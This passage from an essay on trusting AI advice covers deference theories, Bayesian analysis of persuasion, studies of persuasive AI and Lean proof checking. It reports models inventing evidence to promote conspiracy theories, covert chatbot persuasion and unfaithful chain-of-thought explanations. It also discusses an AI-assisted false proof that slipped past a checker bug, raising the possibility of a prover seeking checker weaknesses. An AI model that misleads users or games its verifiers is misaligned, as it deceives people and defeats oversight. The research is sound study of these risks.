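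Lackey objects that people may trust the wrong authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists may judge, as conscientiously as he can, that their leaders are the best guides to the truth. If he then lets their verdicts replace his own reasons, his doubts can't count against what they tell him. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't authorities under a definition that requires them to actually be better placed, but he admits that this doesn't help people who choose badly. Grundmann answers that preemption covers only reasons from within the expert's field. A layperson can still notice that other experts disagree, that the expert has contradicted himself, or that the claim conflicts with another discipline. Jäger points out that in a thoroughly corrupt community, all of these warnings may be missing.

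Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI, because AI systems can shape what users see without their noticing. If a user's news, search results and second opinions all come from similar systems, she may never come across an expert who disagrees. The total evidence view does little to solve this problem, because a person whose whole education came from bad sources has mostly bad reasons of his own to weigh against them.

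Jäger and the philosopher Katherine Dormandy also object that preemption deprives a belief of good support. Suppose you believe something for a good reason and then learn that an authority agrees. Preemption requires you to stop basing the belief on your reason and base it only on the authority's agreement. Dormandy argues that two reasons can support a belief better than one if they are independent and neither makes the other less likely. The rise from 95% to 98% when you and the machine agree is an example. Preemptionists again reply that this counts evidence twice, but that is correct only if the authority has already used your reason.

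The philosopher Arnon Keren defends preemption by arguing that to trust a speaker is to stop taking precautions against being misled. If you keep relying on your own reasons as a safeguard, you don't fully trust the speaker. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees and that Keren hasn't shown when complete trust is rational. The argument is also hard to apply to machines, because it starts from a speaker who invites you to take her word for something. As Bell observes, present AI systems probably lack the intentions this requires.

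### When a verdict seems absurd

Preemptionists disagree about what to do when an authority's verdict seems obviously false, as when a trusted doctor prescribes 4,000 pills. Zagzebski thinks you can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Grundmann objects that her view doesn't allow this. If the doctor's verdict has replaced your reasons against taking the pills, you can't use those reasons to discredit the doctor, just as you can't use the widgets' looking red to discredit the report about the red light.

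Grundmann also warns that a true verdict can seem absurd. If someone added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the Earth's equator and held it at an even height all the way round, it would be about 1.9 metres off the ground (12 / 2π), whatever the size of the planet. Most people guess that the gap would be almost nothing. Someone who trusted that strong impression over a mathematician's answer would be wrong.

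A rough comparison of probabilities shows how the two cases differ. Doctors make slips of the pen or the tongue perhaps once in a few thousand prescriptions, but the chance that anyone needs 4,000 pills is far smaller, so the prescription is most likely a slip. In the rope case, untrained people often misjudge such lengths, while mathematicians rarely get so simple a question wrong. The weight you give a feeling of absurdity should therefore depend on how often such feelings have been right in similar cases. This supports Zagzebski's conclusion about the pills, but it also means that your own reasons were never wholly replaced, since you used them to decide whether to defer.

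### Handing over decisions

Philosophers have also used probability theory to study deference. The simplest rule is that if you learn an expert's probabilities, you should adopt them as your own. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that this rule fails for "modest" experts, who aren't certain what the expert opinion is, even though it is their own.

In one of their examples, you are undecided between two possibilities, *a* and *b*. The expert gives *a* a probability of 90% if *a* is true, and only 20% if *b* is true. If you learn that the expert's probability for *a* is 90%, you should be certain of *a* rather than adopt that number, because the expert would have given 20% if *b* were true. The expert can't draw the same conclusion unless it is certain what its own probabilities are.

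A popular repair, adopting the probabilities that the expert would have after learning its own probabilities, is too permissive. Suppose a source gives 80% to whichever of two possibilities is false. If it learned its own probabilities, it could work out the truth, so it counts as an expert under the repaired rule. Yet anyone who bet on its actual probabilities would lose every time.

Dorst and colleagues propose instead that you defer to a source when, for any decision, you would rather let its probabilities settle the matter than choose by your own. They prove that this is equivalent to the following condition, in which X is any quantity, t is any number and E is an estimate:

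E_you(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

If all you learn is that the expert's estimate of something is at least t, your own estimate should become at least t. This principle is provably equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

This is a demanding standard, and the doctor's system doesn't meet it. Suppose she has looked at a scan and thinks there is a 70% chance of cancer, and the system will report either 95% or 5%. If she orders a biopsy straight away, the expected cost is 0.3, the chance that it is needless. If she lets the system's number settle the matter, the chance of a missed cancer is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and the chance of a needless biopsy is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. With a missed cancer 12 times as bad, the expected cost is

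0.035 × 12 + 0.015 = 0.435

She should make this decision herself, even though the system is right far more often than she is, because its 5% figure doesn't take into account what she has seen. If it did, she could let the system decide.

People should rarely trust a source equally on every subject. Dorst and colleagues note that you might defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They therefore suggest limiting the standard to decisions that depend on a particular question.

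People are also rarely certain that a source is better placed than they are. Lange cites a model by the philosopher Bokros as formal support for total evidence views. It judges beliefs by their accuracy alone, and under uncertainty it mixes the two opinions. Suppose you are 90% sure that a machine is better placed than you, it gives a claim a 95% chance, and you would have given it 30%. The mixture is

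0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885

As you become surer of the machine, your own opinion counts for less, and preemption is what remains when you are completely sure.

But mixing your estimate with the machine's can't be the right method when you have evidence that the machine lacks. If you had given the claim 70% instead of 30%, the mixture would be 92.5%, which is lower than the machine's own estimate even though you both think the claim is likely. If your errors are independent of the machine's, your agreement should raise the estimate to 98%.

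### Can a machine have this kind of authority?

Hauswald defines authority widely enough to include sources without beliefs, and thinks that some AI systems qualify. Lange agrees and points out that AI systems already do much of the work of human advisers. In some fields they make fewer errors than specialists, and the gap between them and their users resembles the gap between experts and laypeople. AI systems are opaque, as human experts often are.

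In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario and colleagues deny that AI systems have the understanding expertise requires. They also reject the idea that people could have a duty to rely on such systems because their predictions are highly accurate. They think any such duty concerns the hybrid of person and system. But the track-record argument doesn't depend on the system understanding anything. If a system that understands nothing is right 95% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, you will still make more mistakes by overruling it. Understanding matters more for knowing when the record will stop being a good guide, and a person who knows the system well may be able to help with that.

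Lange rejects preemption for machines, though it can seem especially attractive there because machines don't get tired and have no careers to protect. A system's success may lead users to assume that it has already considered their reasons when it hasn't, and Grundmann's defence of preemption depends on that assumption. According to Jäger, Wright argues that preemption would also make an authority closed-minded, because it would allow the authority to treat its own belief as replacing any reasons other people offer. A diagnostic system built on that principle would disregard whatever the doctor typed in.

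### Deference with exceptions

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view on which the system's output is a reason to be combined with the user's own. In practice, Lange states it as a rule. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds, and otherwise defer:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
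3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This looks very much like Grundmann's restricted version of preemption:

| Situation | Lange | Grundmann |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the source's domain | Withhold or reconsider deference | The verdict doesn't replace your reasons |
| The source keeps making errors | Withhold or reconsider deference | You may have been wrong to think it an expert |
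| Comparable experts disagree | Withhold or reconsider deference | You may have grounds to reject the verdict |
| You have evidence the source probably lacks | Withhold or reconsider deference | The verdict doesn't replace that evidence |
| None of these | Defer | Defer |

Hexsel, another preemptionist, also defends a narrower version of the view in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, on which people may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases. Lackey, who opposes preemption, concludes in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's.

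The remaining difference concerns confidence. On a consistent total evidence view, even if none of the four conditions holds, you should still be more confident when you agree with the system than when you disagree. Lange's definition implies this, but "otherwise defer" leaves it out. A user who followed the rule literally would be equally confident about the 68 patients and the 32. Counting your own reading as an independent reason under the fourth condition would restore the difference, but then that condition would apply to almost every case and the default would rarely apply.

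### Who judges that an exception applies?

The user usually decides when to make an exception, and she is the less reliable judge. In the earlier example, you get 950 of 1,000 questions right by always adopting the machine's answer. Suppose you make an exception in 60 of the 320 disagreements. If those 60 include all 35 cases in which you are right, you get the other 25 wrong and end up with 960. If you choose no better than at random, you are right in about 7 of the 60 and end up with about 903. So you can gain at most 10 answers, but you lose about 47 if you choose at random and more if you choose worse than that. People who make exceptions mainly when they dislike the answer have no reason to expect the gain.

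However, recognising an exception can be much easier than answering the question. A doctor who couldn't match the system on any scan may still know that nobody has tested it on children. A hospital can write down such limits before anyone sees a verdict, which guards against exceptions that are suspiciously convenient, as Alexander's was. Recurring errors are harder for one user to detect because she sees too few cases, so somebody has to pool the records of many users. Disagreement between authorities is easy to observe, but agreement between two similar systems may be only weak evidence that either is right.

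Only the fourth condition depends mainly on the individual user, and opacity makes it difficult to apply. Suppose the doctor thinks a shadow on a scan is harmless, but the system gives a 95% chance of cancer. If her reason is how the shadow looks, the system has used the same image and is probably better at interpreting it. But she may also know that the patient had pneumonia last month, which can leave a shadow, while the system received only the scan. If recent pneumonia is ten times as common among patients with harmless shadows as among those with cancer, and the system's errors are unrelated to it, the odds of cancer fall from 19:1 to 1.9:1, which lowers the chance from 95% to about 66%. The patient still needs a biopsy, but a surgeon who was thinking of removing part of the lung without one should wait.

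The doctor could make this correction without reading the scan better than the system, though she did have to get the figure of ten roughly right. Lange suggests giving the missing reason to the system and asking for a new assessment, which would leave the weighing to the system, the better judge. That works only if the system responds to good reasons and not to insistence. A hospital can check this by running a copy on old cases with known outcomes, adding a relevant fact to some and an irrelevant one to others, and seeing which additions change its answers.

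## Why a convincing argument from a better reasoner may prove little

The system can also give the doctor its own reasons. Suppose it points out that the shadow has a ragged edge and has grown since the last scan, then answers all her objections, and she agrees that the shadow is probably cancer. She no longer seems to be deferring, because she has assessed the argument herself. But her agreement is almost no evidence of cancer if the system could have convinced her just as easily that the shadow was harmless.

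By Bayes' rule, finding an argument convincing multiplies the odds that its conclusion is true by

P(convinced | conclusion true) / P(convinced | conclusion false)

Suppose a colleague's arguments convince the doctor 80% of the time when the conclusion is true and 20% of the time when it is false. She is four times as likely to be convinced of a true conclusion as a false one, so being convinced should move her from 50% confidence to 80%. A much better arguer convinces her of 95% of true conclusions and 90% of false ones. She is then only 1.06 times as likely to be convinced when the conclusion is true, so being convinced should move her from 50% to about 51%.

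With the better arguer, she learns more when she isn't convinced than when she is. She is unconvinced by 5% of true conclusions and 10% of false ones, so being unconvinced halves the odds that the conclusion is true, and her confidence should fall from 50% to 33%.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured rates like these for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a quiz with two possible answers per question, while a person or the model tried to persuade them to choose one. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that the advice might not be helpful, and human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

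| Persuader | Quiz takers accepted the right answer | Quiz takers accepted the wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |

Claude was more persuasive than people were, whether it argued for a right answer or a wrong one, so a quiz taker's acceptance of its answer was weaker evidence that the answer was right. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be argued for, an answer that a quiz taker accepted from Claude was right about 66% of the time, compared with 71% for one accepted from a person. When quiz takers rejected Claude's answer, it was wrong about 83% of the time. These figures include quiz takers who would have chosen the same answer without any persuasion, so they partly reflect what quiz takers already knew.

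### Learned helplessness

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander describes reading a book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world. The book seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all.

Alexander stopped believing the first crackpot after he read others. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, and others traced it to a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven to him, but they couldn't all be true. If four incompatible theories convince a reader, at least three of them are false. So Alexander could tell that his own conviction was worthless in this field without knowing which theory, if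 any, was right. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and refuses to change his mind, however good the opposing argument sounds.

One objection is that this policy would let people ignore every good argument. Alexander notes that the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird in some circles, so someone raised there could use the policy to dismiss astronomers. He also concedes that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong. He says he applies the policy mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, although he thinks most people should apply it nearly all the time.

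The ratio supports ignoring an argument only when false conclusions would have been about as convincing as true ones. Alexander had evidence of this from the crackpots, but someone who merely dislikes a conclusion doesn't. Even a ratio of exactly 1 leaves people's initial probability unchanged, and that probability may not be tiny, so Alexander goes too far when he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other side is right.

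His policy also depends on being able to defer to professors. If the machine making the argument knows more than the professors, people need some other reason to accept or reject its claims, such as its track record.

### How persuasive the machines are

In the largest test so far, AI systems persuaded people better in written conversation than the best human persuaders did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told which it was, and then rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research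 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Both columns are in points on the 100-point scale. The human figures are relative to a chat about a non-political topic. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

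In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. These results count against Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI would be no more persuasive than humans, although giving pennies to charity does little to harm a person's own interests.

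The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

The number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of persuaders, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05. These correlations don't prove that an extra false claim persuades as well as an extra true one, but they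 give little reason to think that participants were filtering out the false ones.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether true conclusions are easier to argue for. Nearly 4,000 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with its normal safeguards in place, raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. That one-point difference could easily be chance. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than those against.

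Very large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. In a version of the experiment with the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. If we treat all the theories as false, a shift that large multiplies the odds that the model was arguing for the truth by about 2.3. Small shifts were more common when the model was arguing for a conspiracy theory.

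Developers can change these ratios. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. Sometimes it started to defend a theory but ended up arguing against it because the facts did not support it. It could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

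Newer models differed sharply when given permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them and belief fell by 14 points. A convincing argument for a conspiracy theory is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from a model that usually refuses to make one, but readers rarely know what instructions the model has received.

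When a second conversation corrected the model's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But outside an experiment, somebody has to notice the false claims and arrange the correction.

Warnings may not help much. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change the result. Neither did removing the instruction to persuade while still letting the model give facts and counterarguments. The result changed sharply only when the model had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. People were therefore responding to the content and not just to a confident manner, but this is less reassuring if they cannot tell true claims from false ones during the conversation.

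### One open conversation against eight covert weeks

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a relevant moment to argue. They gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to a chatbot they had built, then divided them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end each person in one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

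The eight weeks of covert influence changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the one open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale built from three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade users. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues added features to the site to encourage talk about economics. When it brought up the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers estimate that users who saw its arguments changed their views about twice as much as the whole group did, but still only about a fifth as much as users in the open conversation. A company that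 gave its chatbot bolder instructions might persuade users more, but they would be more likely to notice. Even this restrained version led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased.

The result is reassuring about covert influence on people asking for recipes or travel plans. It is less reassuring for the doctor, because she asks the system for its reasons and reads them carefully, which is much more like the open conversation. Participants in that conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their views. It made supporters of basic income less favourable to the policy and opponents more favourable, so if there is a right answer about the policy, the chatbot moved one of those groups away from it.

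Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less when someone has to act straight away, as the doctor does.

### Does persuasive AI undermine argument itself?

Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, draws a much broader conclusion from two premises:

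1. Within our lifetimes, AI will become far more persuasive than people.
2. Because of technical problems in training, such systems plausibly won't be reliably truthful.

Deller argues that once highly persuasive AI-generated arguments are common, they will create undercutting defeat for beliefs formed through argument. A conclusion may still be true, but finding the argument for it convincing will no longer be a good reason to believe it. Deller also expects the AI systems that produce these arguments to encourage motivated reasoning, since people will be able to request grounds for what they already want to believe.

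The experiments lend some support to both premises, at least for text and for systems told to mislead, but the conclusion also needs evidence about the particular case. The man with the widgets learned that a red light was shining on the widgets in front of him. If he had learned only that some factories use red lights, he would have had much less reason to doubt his eyes.

Suppose 10% of the arguments someone hears come from the AI that convinces her of 95% of true conclusions and 90% of false ones. The rest come from people who convince her of 80% and 20%. She can't tell which are which, and the mix is the same for true and false conclusions. Being convinced then multiplies the odds by

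(0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.80) / (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.20) ≈ 3.0

If half of the arguments come from the AI, the ratio falls to 1.6. So the defeat grows with the share of arguments that come from such systems. People who can identify an argument's source can avoid much of it, because a book printed in 1990, for example, is as good a guide as it ever was.

The inference could also fail because a system that isn't reliably truthful may still be truthful most of the time. Suppose the AI argues for the true side of a question nine times out of ten. Before reading its argument, she should be 90% confident in whatever it is arguing for. If the argument then convinces her, her confidence should rise to about 90.5%. Her belief is well supported, but almost entirely by the system's record rather than by the argument. Deller would be right about the argument, and she would again be deferring to the system.

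Persuasive systems won't necessarily argue for falsehoods. GPT-5.2 mostly wouldn't, even when told to. With some arguments, such as mathematical proofs, people can have every step checked instead of relying on how convincing the whole argument feels.

*Sophistry on steroids* (2025) treats some fears about persuasive AI as overblown. Its main concern is that a few powerful actors will dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. This could mislead people without any false claims. Someone who hears 37 accurate points for a policy and none against it may badly misjudge whether to support it.

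### Questions with no answer key

Even a well-intentioned system could persuade people of something false. If its advice on lung scans were wrong, biopsies would eventually reveal the error. No comparable test would expose a mistaken theory about which beings deserve moral concern, and people who accepted it might reorganise their society around it.

Ordinary training could produce such a system. Suppose a developer wants a model that is good at moral philosophy, so the developer asks it for arguments and rewards the ones that professional philosophers rate highly. This trains the model to convince philosophers. It also trains the model to be right, but only to the extent that philosophers find true conclusions easier to accept than false ones.

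At present, an expert's change of mind is reasonably good evidence in many fields, and new ideas spread partly because experts can recognise the good ones. If a system could convince experts of anything, then, like Alexander with ancient history, they could not treat being convinced as good evidence that a claim was true. One reply is that such a system would know more than the experts, so people could listen to it instead. That assumes that a system gets better at finding the right answer as it gets better at persuading, and nobody can check this in ethics.

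Researchers could still measure part of the problem. They could have the system argue for "yes" on many moral questions with one group of people, and for "no" on the same questions with a similar group. If every question has one right answer, exactly one of each pair of arguments is for a false conclusion. Suppose the two success rates add up, on average, to 185%. The rate for true conclusions can't be more than 100%, so the rate for false ones must be at least 85%, and the ratio can't be higher than

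1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18

The researchers would know that finding this system's moral arguments convincing is nearly worthless as evidence, without having settled any moral questions. But the test can't show that a system is trustworthy, because a total of 100% could mean that it convinces people of 80% of true conclusions and 20% of false ones, or the reverse. The test also won't work if moral questions have no right answers, as some philosophers believe.

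### Does it help to see the model's reasoning?

Lack and colleagues think a model's displayed chain of thought mostly makes the model look as if it understands, rather than helping people judge its conclusions. They point out that the text a model generates before its answer serves mainly to give it more room for computation. Users often see only a summary of that text, sometimes written by a smaller model, or a label such as "evaluating". Lack and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random, and a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. They conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs.

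That goes too far. Their paper offers a conceptual argument and no experiment of its own, and an argument can be good even if it isn't how the model reached its answer. If a model explains that 8,051 isn't prime because it equals 83 × 97, anyone can check the multiplication, and it doesn't matter whether the model found those factors by calculation or by luck. An unfaithful explanation is dangerous when people use it for other purposes, such as working out whether the model will make similar mistakes elsewhere or has a hidden goal.

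The doctor can use the system's explanation in the same way. She can check a claim that the shadow has grown by measuring it against the last scan. But her agreement that an edge looks ragged adds little, because the system probably reads the image better than she does.

A hospital could test whether the explanations help by showing doctors old cases, some that the system got right and some that it got wrong, each with its explanation, and counting how many of the right and wrong answers they accept. If they accept 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the explanations may be helping, and the hospital can compare those rates with the rates for doctors who saw only the answers. If they accept 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, the hospital should tell them not to treat their own agreement as a second opinion.

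## What can be checked without trusting the machine

Once the doctor has measured the shadow against the last scan, she doesn't need to trust the system about whether the shadow has grown. Few of the system's other claims are as easy to test. Mathematical proofs are easier to check because they break down into steps that a simple program can verify, however the prover found the proof.

If a proof has 100 steps, with 20 plausible options at each, someone searching blindly would face 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. Someone given the right sequence would only have to check 100 steps. Real provers search much more cleverly, but checking a proof still takes far less work than finding one.

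Checking an answer takes less work than finding it only if the machine produces something to check. A chess program that finds a forced mate in three moves can list a reply to every defence, and a patient beginner can go through the list. If the program only rates a move as the best one in a complicated position, no list short enough to read would prove that it is.

### How a proof assistant works

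A formal proof is one in which every step has been checked, down to the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that people leave the checking to software called a proof assistant. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), mathematicians' favourite proof assistant is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

The user gives Lean a statement and a proof, both written in Lean's language. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of rules and accepts or rejects it. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, so people can use a proof from a system they don't trust.

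Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the blog Xena, gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. No valid proof of it exists, so people would soon notice the mistake. A mistake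 that made the statement true but trivial would be more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass every machine check.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The points where the function equals zero carry information about how the prime numbers are spread out. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these points have real part ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

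On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) recounts that he published 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, without a paper, and wrote openly that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he did not release.

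Reading the prose version at five minutes a page would take about ten years of full-time work. A program called con-leche checked the Lean proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to the release-day log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced their verdict a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct, and expresses "full confidence" in the result. It follows four questions that Buzzard had published the week before:

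| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the real one? | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's definition |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

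Some results still needed interpreting. Two checkers bundled with a newer version of Lean declined the proof rather than rejecting it, because they didn't support one construction in it. A more recent copy of con-leche accepted the proof. Another checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, then passed them when Sutherland raised the limit.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records checks of both the original and the compact version. The compact version proves exactly the same theorems, and all six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run.

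Few of the mathematicians who now believe the Riemann hypothesis ran the checks themselves, so most are deferring to the people who wrote and ran the checkers, not to Claude. Anyone who doubts those people can download the proof and repeat the checks on a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory. A checked proof is much better evidence than a convincing argument, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of something false.

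### What people still had to judge

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was the easy part. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the files, shows that just two of them contain the whole claim. In ordinary notation, the main theorem is that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no finite value at 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before the proof appeared. If Alpöge or Claude had changed the definition to suit the proof, the comparison programs would have detected the change.

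Other statements are much harder to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. A proof does rule out some errors, because if a wrong definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if the code defined "simple group" too narrowly, the theorem would be easier to prove than the real one, and the proof would still succeed.

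People can also read too much into the words "checked in Lean". OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

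Even when the code proves the right theorem, the written proof beside it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI translating a flawed argument into code that compiles can replace it with a different argument that works, without saying so. The discrepancy matters to someone learning the method from the paper, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about all possible texts, so people can still compare a particular paper with its code.

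People also have to decide which axioms to accept. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty, even without a rule for picking one. The third lets a proof treat related objects as the same object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction. Few mathematicians would object to these. The list would also have shown any use of "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof.

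The checkers themselves can also fail. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker that someone else had written in a different programming language.

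Two checkers that each miss one false proof in a thousand would both miss only one in a million, provided that their failures are independent and the errors in the proofs are accidental. The false disproof put an expression that the old version of nanoda accepted in exactly the place that Lean's kernel did not check. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A prover that searches for weaknesses in every checker at once is like the program that beat KataGo. A long record of catching accidental errors is weak evidence of how checkers will fare against such a prover.

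In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) responds to the episode by questioning the value of independent checkers. He knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compares carrying the extra proof data to towing a spare car that also won't start. De Moura's account weakens the point, because nanoda's developers had fixed their bug the week before and an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

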